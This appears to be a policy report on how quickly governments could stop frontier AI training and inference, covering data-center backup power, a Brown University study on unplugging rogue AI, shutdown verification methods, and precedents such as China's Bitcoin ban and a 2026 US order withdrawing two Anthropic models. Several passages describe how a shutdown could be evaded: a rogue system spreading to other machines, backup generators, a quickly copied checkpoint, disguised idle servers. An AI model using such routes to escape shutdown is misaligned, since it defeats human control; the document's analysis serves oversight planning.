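Two large accidents in northern Virginia, which has the world's biggest concentration of data centers, show how well backup power works. In July 2024 a fault on a 230-kilovolt transmission line made the local voltage dip several times in quick succession. About 60 data centers, by Reuters' count, switched to backup power almost at once and took around 1,500 megawatts of demand off the grid. The *Incident Review* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid, found that data centers accounted for the entire drop in demand.

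These customers' own protective equipment, not the power company, had disconnected them from the grid, and grid operators had not anticipated it, according to the American Public Power Association. The equipment counts voltage dips, and after the third within a short period it moves the site to backup power until someone reconnects it. Bauer (2025), in a presentation on the incident, calls this a "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. According to POWER Magazine, designers make the equipment so sensitive because a crashed rack of servers is very expensive and moving to batteries costs almost nothing. Operators copied the same designs from campus to campus, so their sites tend to disconnect together.

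In this event, the grid lost as much demand as a large city uses, but the data centers were built to carry on computing. A government planning a freeze therefore can't assume that taking data centers off the grid will stop them.

The sudden loss of demand is also dangerous. Power plants keep producing for a moment after customers disconnect, so the grid's frequency rises, and voltage rises because less power is flowing through the lines. Engineers have traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of a power plant, not of customers, according to NS Energy's summary of NERC's findings. If frequency or voltage rises too far, other equipment disconnects to protect itself, and the disruption can spread.

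Accounts differ on how close Virginia came to that point. Quartz (2026) reports that the regional grid operator, PJM, and the local utility, Dominion, had to scramble to prevent widespread blackouts. But NERC found that the frequency stayed within safe limits, although operators had to act to bring the voltage back down.

The accidents have since grown. NERC counted two losses of more than 1,000 megawatts in 2025, according to POWER Magazine. On July 22, 2026, northern Virginia's data centers tripped offline again, in the largest such event in PJM's history. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, puts the loss at 3,800 megawatts, about two and a half times the 2024 loss. According to Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*, NERC has also issued its most serious kind of alert, Level 3, which requires power companies to act on the problem.

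In November, NERC and PJM sent federal regulators separate proposals for reliability rules that would cover large computing sites (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). One aim is to keep data centers connected to the grid during brief disturbances. Such rules could give grid operators better information about which sites use the most power and how they behave, but they would not help anyone switch off an AI system.

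A freeze could cause the same kind of shock even if every operator obeyed. The five leading American developers used computing power equal to about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, this would require around 5,300 megawatts, and the true figure is probably higher because older chips use more electricity for the same work. If all the developers' chips stopped in the same second, more demand could be lost than in July 2026. The loss would be spread over several regional grids, and idle chips would still draw some power, so the danger to any one grid would be smaller than the total suggests.

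The solution is to stop the machines in stages. If operators across the country reduced demand by a total of 100 megawatts a minute, they would need about 53 minutes to shed 5,300 megawatts, a small part of the time a freeze would realistically take. But someone has to plan the order in which sites stop, and PJM and the other grid operators would need a warning, so the government should have telephone numbers for them as well as for the developers.

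### The Brown University report

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan et al., October 2026), published by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, is the most detailed study of cutting power to an AI system. It lists six responses in order of escalation and puts a power cut last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
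| 1 | Detect and monitor the problem | Developer or the company using the model | Nobody sees it in time |
| 2 | Disconnect the system voluntarily and revoke its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | Some accounts are unknown to the company |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' machines |
| 4 | Shut down the data center | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
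| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's owner | Officials must reach many private companies, and one missed connection is enough |
| 6 | Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system also has machines abroad |

The last step matters only when the earlier ones have failed. Colgan and colleagues say this could happen if the developer is unwilling or unable to act, if the company's own controls are compromised, or if people cannot agree quickly enough that an emergency exists. They add that a capable system might cause some of these failures itself, and that cutting the power is unlikely to work if the system can move to other machines faster than officials can act.

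The study identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail. For example, the building where the system is running may be hard to find, because the sites that can run a model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. Other obstacles include legal and institutional uncertainties and backup power, which kept data centers running in two recent grid events.

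The study's main conclusion is that if officials decided tomorrow to stop an AI system by cutting its electricity, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law." Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. Their drafters did not imagine that a computing facility could harm people thousands of miles away. The federal emergency power over electricity, section 202(c), exists to keep power flowing, and Texas's new law on large customers deals with shortages. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the system could have spread by then.

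That finding is persuasive for the kind of case the study considers, in which a moderately dangerous system is in a known building and its operator will not cooperate. In a much graver emergency, as Colgan and colleagues acknowledge, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. In a milder one, the operator would probably cooperate, so nobody would need to cut off grid power.

Congress would probably speed up a shutdown more by authorizing officials to enter a data center and switch it off than by making it easier to disconnect the site from the grid, because backup generators can keep the machines running. Suppose a court takes 12 hours to approve a power cut, and the data center has fuel for 48. The machines would run for 60 hours. A law that eliminated the court delay would remove only the first 12, while an order that made the operator or the police open the breakers inside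 the building would also remove nearly all of the other 48.

The study covers only American authority over models already in use, so its conclusion does not apply to training sites with little backup power.

### China's state-owned grid

China would have far less trouble getting a power company to act. Two companies owned by the central government, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, supply most of the country. A third, Inner Mongolia Power, belongs to the regional government and supplies western Inner Mongolia, including the area around Huawei's Horinger campus. The Party appoints the heads of these companies, and the Emergency Response Law covers control of the electricity supply, so a grid dispatcher would have no reason to wait for a court order.

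The state owns China's power grid, but each data center's operator owns its backup batteries and generators, which are the same kind that American data centers have. China's national design standard for data centers recommends about 15 minutes of battery power and 12 hours of generator fuel for the most critical sites. A site with those reserves could keep running for about 12 hours if State Grid disconnected it and did nothing else.

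Chinese officials could shorten that time more easily than American ones. State-owned companies sell much of the country's diesel, so the government could stop deliveries with a few phone calls. Police could also enter the site and have the generators switched off without waiting for a court. Both measures rely on the state's general authority rather than its ownership of the grid. Police could instead order the operator to cancel its computing jobs, which would be faster and would not harm the equipment.

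The grid companies might even advise against a sudden cut, because an abrupt loss of demand can destabilize the grid in China too, the problem that worried NERC. Disconnecting any one site would cause a smaller shock than Virginia's in 2024. Horinger has about 170 megawatts of computing hardware, roughly a ninth of the demand Virginia's grid lost. The risk would rise if Beijing disconnected a whole hub at once.

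State ownership therefore removes most of the legal problem that Colgan and colleagues describe, but the police and the operator still have to deal with backup power. If the operator of a Chinese site cooperates, the grid hardly matters. If not, China would save perhaps the 12 hours that an American court might take, plus some of the time that the backup fuel would have lasted.

### Checking that the machines have stopped

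Virginia's accidents also show how an inspector could be fooled. When a site switches to its generators, the utility's meter falls to zero while the computers keep running. To verify a halt, an inspector has to measure electricity between the backup equipment and the servers. Exhaust or heat from the generators would be another warning sign, and satellites could be used to look for the heat.

A power reading can confirm that an entire data center is off, but it can miss a small group of chips still running at a site that is partly in use. The smallest cluster in Barnett's range for frontier training has 10,000 GPUs. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, a cluster with the computing power of 10,000 H100s would need about 9 megawatts, less than 1% of that site's 946 megawatts. Ordinary changes in demand could easily hide a load that small. Inspectors would need meters on each hall or row of servers,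 and most would have to rely on the operator's meters.

Network traffic helps to distinguish inference from training. A model that serves customers receives requests from outside and sends back answers, so when this traffic stops, public inference has stopped too. Training depends on fast links between servers, so an operator could make large training runs impractical by slowing those links while still allowing inference. Barnett and colleagues list such limits among the controls a government could apply to a data center, along with efforts to identify the type of work from measurements taken outside the machines.

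| Method | What it can confirm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Power meters beside the servers | A whole hall is off | A small cluster in a busy site |
| Traffic to and from the site | The model has no outside users | Training, or use inside the company |
| Traffic between servers | A large training run has ended | Inference on single servers |
| Inspection | Servers are off and cables unplugged | Copies of the weights or checkpoint elsewhere |

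Inspection is the slowest method but can settle the most questions. Inspectors can compare the number of servers with the operator's records, read the scheduler's log, seal cables or breakers, and leave tamper-resistant cameras behind. Barnett and colleagues consider regular inspections and continuous monitoring of data centers technically ready, unlike selective software controls. This favours switching off everything at a site over letting some work continue.

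The checkpoint is the hardest thing to account for. Over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, a company could send a 12-terabyte checkpoint to another site in about 16 minutes. An inspector who arrived three hours later could find the original in place and not know that a copy existed. Officials could reduce this risk by having the network provider limit outgoing traffic just before they deliver the order, and by then checking the records of what left the site. For inspectors, a halt begins when data can no longer leave the site, which may be before the chips stop.

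### Shutdowns nobody has timed

Most of the figures above come from software settings, equipment designs and accidents. No developer has published how long it takes to deliberately stop all its training and inference. The outages happened to companies that wanted to restore service as soon as possible, so they provide little evidence of how staff would respond if the government ordered them to stop and their managers disagreed. Engineers might delay to consult a lawyer, or might be off duty when the order came.

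The accidents also don't show how well machines would hold up during a long freeze. Cooling systems and batteries need maintenance, and a large cluster can take hours to restart after a complete loss of power because engineers have to find the parts that failed. Operators who fear this damage may prefer to leave their servers idling, which would make it harder for officials to tell a stopped data center from a working one.

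A timed drill could fill some of these gaps at little cost. Developers already interrupt their training runs for maintenance, and one of these interruptions could begin with an unannounced call from a government official. On the assumptions used earlier, stopping 100,000 chips for an hour would cost a company about $250,000. The government could record how long its call took to reach an engineer, how long the chips took to go idle, and whether its inspectors could tell idle chips from running ones.

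## How quickly past government orders took effect

No government has ordered a halt to all frontier training, so the closest precedents are orders that stopped other machines, or a single AI service, on known dates. These cases can show how long an order took to have its first and maximum effects, how much kept running, and what later restarted.

### China's closure of its Bitcoin mines

In 2021 China shut down its Bitcoin mining industry, which filled warehouses with specialised chips. Miners use these chips to guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle. Whoever finds it first adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and earns new coins. The network's computing power, called its hash rate, is the number of guesses it makes per second. One exahash per second is a billion billion guesses per second.

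The crackdown began on May 21 with one sentence from a State Council committee on financial stability, chaired by Vice-Premier Liu He. The committee promised to "crack down on bitcoin mining and trading behaviour", according to South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies*. The State Council's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021) describes a meeting about the financial sector in general. The committee set policy and did not cite a law against mining. Officials acted partly because they had concluded that miners' demand for electricity was encouraging illegal and dangerous coal extraction, according to Fortune's *What helped spur China’s crypto crackdown?* (2021).

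Some miners did not wait for an order. Lau (2021) reported in *Crypto miners pull out of China as Beijing intensifies its crypto crackdown* that companies were already leaving the country three days after the meeting. Provinces then acted one at a time. DSHR's Blog (2021) names Qinghai, Xinjiang and Yunnan as early targets. Miners in Sichuan, the second-largest mining province, hoped officials would spare them because they ran mostly on hydropower.

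Sichuan's order came on Friday, June 18, and its steps resemble the later stages of an AI freeze:

1. **Transmit.** The province's planning commission and energy bureau sent a joint notice to city governments and state-owned power companies. CoinDesk published a translation, in which the province tells local governments to be "more aware of their political stance".
2. **Execute.** Power companies had to stop supplying 26 suspected mines by Sunday and cut off any others they found. They began with mines that used state-supplied electricity and moved on to private supplies later, according to The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply*.
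3. **Verify.** The planning commission tracked daily reports of electricity use, Verdict reported, and the power companies had a week to report what they had found.

Ye and Feng, who verified the notice, describe it as a reversal of the province's earlier leniency. Sichuan's power companies had two days to carry out the order, but they received it four weeks after the committee met in Beijing. Beijing may have been in no hurry, so the delay does not show how fast it could have moved.

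About 90% of China's Bitcoin mining capacity had shut down by June 22, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *90% of China's Bitcoin mining capacity shut down*. The formal nationwide ban did not come until September, according to Forkast's *China banned Bitcoin mining and became world’s No.2 Bitcoin miner*.

### How much mining really stopped

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimates each country's share of mining using location data from mining pools, in which miners combine their computing power and share the rewards. The table combines the centre's publications with monthly figures that Fortune (2021) and The Cryptonomist took from its data.

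| Month | China's reported share of world mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| January 2021 | 53% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| May 2021 | 44% |
| June 2021 | 34% |
| July and August 2021 | about 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |

China's share was already falling before the government acted, as Rauchs (2021) described at the time in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, so the crackdown did not cause the whole drop from 75%. But the fall in June was sudden. The world's hash rate dropped by 38% that month, which Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, takes as a sign that Chinese miners stopped at about the same time. Miners cannot easily fake this figure, because anyone can estimate the total from how fast the network solves its puzzles. The hash rate reached its low point on June 27, 37 days after the committee's statement.

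The reported share of zero is much less reliable. In September alone, 30 exahashes per second of mining reappeared in the Chinese data. That was too fast for miners to have found or built so many hidden sites, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). More likely, many miners had never stopped. They had appeared to be abroad by using foreign proxy servers or virtual private networks, which hide a computer's location, and later grew confident enough to use Chinese ones.

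The centre's figures allow a rough estimate of how many:

August: 42.74 exahashes in the US ÷ 35.4% = about 121 worldwide, none of it reported in China

September: 30.47 exahashes in China ÷ 22.29% = about 137 worldwide, leaving 106 outside China

Reported mining outside China therefore fell by about 15 exahashes in a month when the world total grew by 16. If those 15 exahashes had been in China all along, the miners who ignored the order in August had a little under a fifth of China's January computing power. At its most effective, the order would then have stopped around 80% of China's mining. Some of the fall could have other causes, such as miners abroad switching off.

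By January 2022, China had about 40 exahashes again, roughly half of its level a year earlier. Some miners had spread their machines across small sites, including off-grid ones, and others had moved abroad. The US share of world mining rose from 16.8% in April 2021 to 35.4% in August, and Kazakhstan's rose from 8.2% to 18.1%. China had sharply cut mining on its own territory, but the world's hash rate was lower for only about six months and had almost fully recovered by late December.

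### Why mines are an imperfect comparison

Bitcoin mines and AI data centers both hold thousands of specialised chips, use a lot of electricity and often belong to private companies. With either, officials can look for unusual power use and order a state-owned grid company to disconnect the site.

A cryptocurrency mine is easier to switch off than an AI data center. Miners seldom pay for large backup generators because an hour without power costs them only an hour's earnings, whereas an AI data center may have batteries and days of diesel. No hospital or bank depends on a particular mine. Beijing also wanted to end mining, but it is spending heavily to expand AI, so officials would have more reason to hesitate before closing an AI site.

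A mine is also easier to hide and split up. Each mining machine works almost independently, so ten machines earn about as much in a barn as in a warehouse. The return of hidden mining therefore suggests that some inference could continue in secret during a freeze, especially with open-weight models, which can also run on scattered servers. It is weaker evidence about training, because a developer could not spread a frontier training run across many small sites and finish it on time.

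Anyone could see the effect of the Bitcoin mining order within days because Bitcoin's hash rate is public. There is no similar public total for AI computing, so if a fifth of the chips covered by a freeze kept running, people outside the companies might not notice.

### Overnight factory closures in Sichuan

Sichuan acted much faster a year later, when a heat wave and drought cut its hydropower supply. On August 14, 2022, provincial officials and the grid company told industrial customers in 19 of the province's 21 cities and prefectures to stop production from midnight to save electricity for homes. The order was to last until August 20, but officials extended it to August 25.

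China's power-rationing rules help explain the speed. Local officials list in advance which customers must cut their use and in what order, so in a shortage they need only activate the plan. Factories could keep a small supply for safety equipment. The order concerned factories, so it is weak evidence of how officials would treat a data center that serves customers around the clock. But it shows that a Chinese province with a list ready can go from a notice to a wide industrial stoppage overnight.

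### Chatbots during the 2025 entrance exam

In June 2025, several Chinese chatbots stopped helping with photographs of exam questions while more than 13 million students were due to take the gaokao, the national university entrance exam. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen refused to answer questions about test papers, Bloomberg reported. Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi turned off photo recognition altogether during exam hours. The chatbots told users who asked that the limits were meant to keep the exam fair.

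No government order behind the episode has come to light, though people sometimes cite it as proof that Beijing can switch off AI at will. Regulators may have given an instruction privately. The companies also had their own reasons to act, since helping someone cheat in a national exam can be a crime in China and a scandal would have hurt business. Because no order has a known date, nobody can calculate how long one took to work.

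The case shows that four competing companies could restrict the same feature over the same few days. They had plenty of time to prepare, because the government sets the exam dates well in advance. The restriction was also limited, since the chatbots still answered other questions and a student who had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept using it.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

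Of these cases, only the US government's order to Anthropic forced a company to withdraw a frontier AI model. Anthropic had released its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

After hearing of the order, programmer Simon Willison wrote a script to time the end of the service. It sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute and recorded whether the model replied. The table combines his results, from *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), with copies of two outage notices, IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The notices' times appear to be in UTC, and the table converts them to Eastern time.

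| Time on June 12 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the formal order |
| about 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended access |
| 9:01 p.m. | Willison can still use Fable 5 |
| about 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud tells customers that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions |
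| 9:58 p.m. | Willison's script gets its last answer |
| 9:59 p.m. | The next request fails |

This user lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after the formal order. About three and a half of those hours passed before Anthropic posted its notice, which suggests that the company needed more time to decide how to comply than to change its software. The informal demand had no visible effect, and the models were still running more than seven hours after its deadline.

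Willison could also use Fable 5 for more than an hour after the notice announced that access had ended. Different customers may have lost access at different times. An official who relied on the notice would have thought the shutdown was complete at least an hour too early, and one ordinary account was enough to reveal the mistake.

### What the order left running

The order's license requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter applied to foreigners of every nationality but cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, a choice Harvard Law Review calls odd.

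According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. The order probably cut off close to 100% of access to the two models it named, since both were closed. All of Anthropic's other models stayed online, and the error message in Willison's test recommended one of them, Opus 4.8.

The order may have done almost nothing to limit access to the dangerous ability that worried officials. Amazon's researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, which an American order could not have withdrawn. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger.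 According to Rozenshtein, the Trump adviser David Sacks considered the problem far more serious and said it could make a cyberweapon work.

The order did not stop training, and Anthropic could still use its chips for other work. During the suspension, the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The restriction may still have slowed some research, because Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the two models for two weeks.

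### Why access came back

Access returned in stages:

- **June 26, after 14 days.** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's own could use it too, Tech Policy Press reports.
- **June 30, after 18 days.** Lutnick formally withdrew the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).
- **July 1, after 19 days.** Fable 5 returned for users around the world on Anthropic's own services. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms were to follow.

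The main technical change was the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Government testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were very strong. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to future models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and computing power for government tests.

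Politics and business probably mattered too. According to Transformer, on June 12 an official wanted the model locked down until the government's own security was stronger, which might take a few weeks. Rozenshtein noted that both sides wanted a quick settlement, partly because a long ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

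The case is therefore good evidence that Washington can get one cooperative company to withdraw one service within an evening, but poor evidence that officials can judge within a day whether they should. In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said he did not know whether the flaw needed fixing within half a day or left time for discussion. The administration has not published its review framework, and Conner points out that the public does not know who may see it. A second order might follow clearer rules, or it might be as hurried as the first.

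### Clearing the skies on September 11, 2001

The fastest large shutdown in American history was the grounding of aircraft on September 11, 2001, when hijackers flew two airliners into the World Trade Center and a third into the Pentagon. At about 9:25 a.m. the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, stopped all takeoffs. Fifty-six minutes after the first plane hit the World Trade Center, at 9:42, the manager on duty at the FAA's national command center, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft in American airspace to land at the nearest airport.

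About 4,500 airliners and private planes were in the air when the order came. Pilots began to divert within minutes, and by about 12:15 p.m., just over two and a half hours after the order, no ordinary civilian flights remained in the air. Military, police and medical flights could continue, and more than 200 flights from overseas landed in Canada instead. Airlines began flying again on September 13 under new security rules, but many private pilots had to wait longer.

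Airlines and private owners had the planes, but the FAA had several advantages that no government has over AI computing:

- Controllers could see most of the aircraft on radar and knew who was flying them. No agency has a live list of training runs or of the servers that run a given model.
- Controllers were already talking to the pilots by radio. An AI regulator would first have to find the right engineer, possibly at night and possibly at more than one company.
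- Federal law clearly put the FAA in charge of the airspace, and pilots routinely obeyed its controllers. No American law gives an official the same authority over a data center.
- Pilots land on every flight, so the order asked for a familiar action at an unfamiliar time and place. Engineers stop individual computing jobs just as routinely, but they have never stopped a whole company's at a government's request.
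- A plane must come down when its fuel runs low. A server can keep running for as long as it has electricity, and a copy of its model can start again elsewhere.

Officials ordering an AI shutdown might need to reach only five to nine American companies, while the FAA's controllers had to speak to thousands of pilots. A call to the right engineer could also stop a training run faster than an airliner can land.

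Rehearsal probably played only a small part in clearing the airspace in 2001. The United States and Canada had cleared their civilian airspace for several hours at a time in exercises called Sky Shield between 1960 and 1962, but few of the controllers on duty in 2001 could have taken part. The controllers' everyday practice seems to have been enough, which suggests that a government might not need elaborate exercises to shut down AI if it were in regular contact with the companies' engineers.

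### Do these cases support the view that China is faster?

On balance, past orders do not show that China acts faster than the United States. The quickest measured stop of an AI service was American. After China ordered cryptocurrency mines to close, mining took 37 days to fall to its lowest level, though that order covered many more owners and shut down the machines as well. The US government has never ordered private owners to switch off computing hardware on a similar scale. A fair comparison would require a Chinese order to withdraw one chatbot in an emergency or an American order to close dozens of data centers, and there is no known example of either.

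The cases suggest that preparation matters more than the political system. Sichuan stopped its factories overnight because officials had a list of customers and a grid company ready to act. The FAA cleared the airspace because its controllers were already in contact with the planes. When Beijing set a goal for Bitcoin mining and left the details to the provinces, the second-largest mining province took four weeks to issue its order.

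This is a small and biased sample. These orders are well known partly because they worked, and an order that companies quietly ignored would have left fewer records. China's committee had announced its aim weeks before most mines closed, and the chatbot companies knew the exam dates months ahead. Only the American orders and the factory closures came with less than a day's formal notice, and in June Anthropic had already received an informal demand. None of these orders required anyone to stop a training run, and no AI system was trying to avoid being stopped.

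The times below run from the order, or from the committee's statement in the case of Bitcoin mining.

| Order | Legal basis | First effect | Full effect | Reach | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mines, China, May 2021 | Policy statement, then provincial notices | Within 3 days | 37 days to the low point | Reported as nearly 100%, perhaps about 80% | About half of China's mining by January 2022, and the world total by about December 2021 |
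| Factories, Sichuan, August 2022 | Power-rationing rules | Overnight | Probably within a day | Industrial customers in 19 of 21 cities and prefectures | Production, after officials lifted the limits |
| Exam-week chatbot limits, China, June 2025 | No known order | Unknown | In place during exam hours | Photo features of at least four chatbots | The features, after the exam |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, United States, June 2026 | Export controls | Between 3.5 and 4.6 hours | About 4.6 hours for one timed user | Nearly all access to two models, no effect on training | Partial access after 14 days, global access to Fable 5 after 19 |
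| Civilian airspace, United States, September 2001 | FAA authority over airspace | Minutes | About 2.5 hours | Nearly all civilian aircraft, with exemptions | Airline flights after two days, many private flights later |
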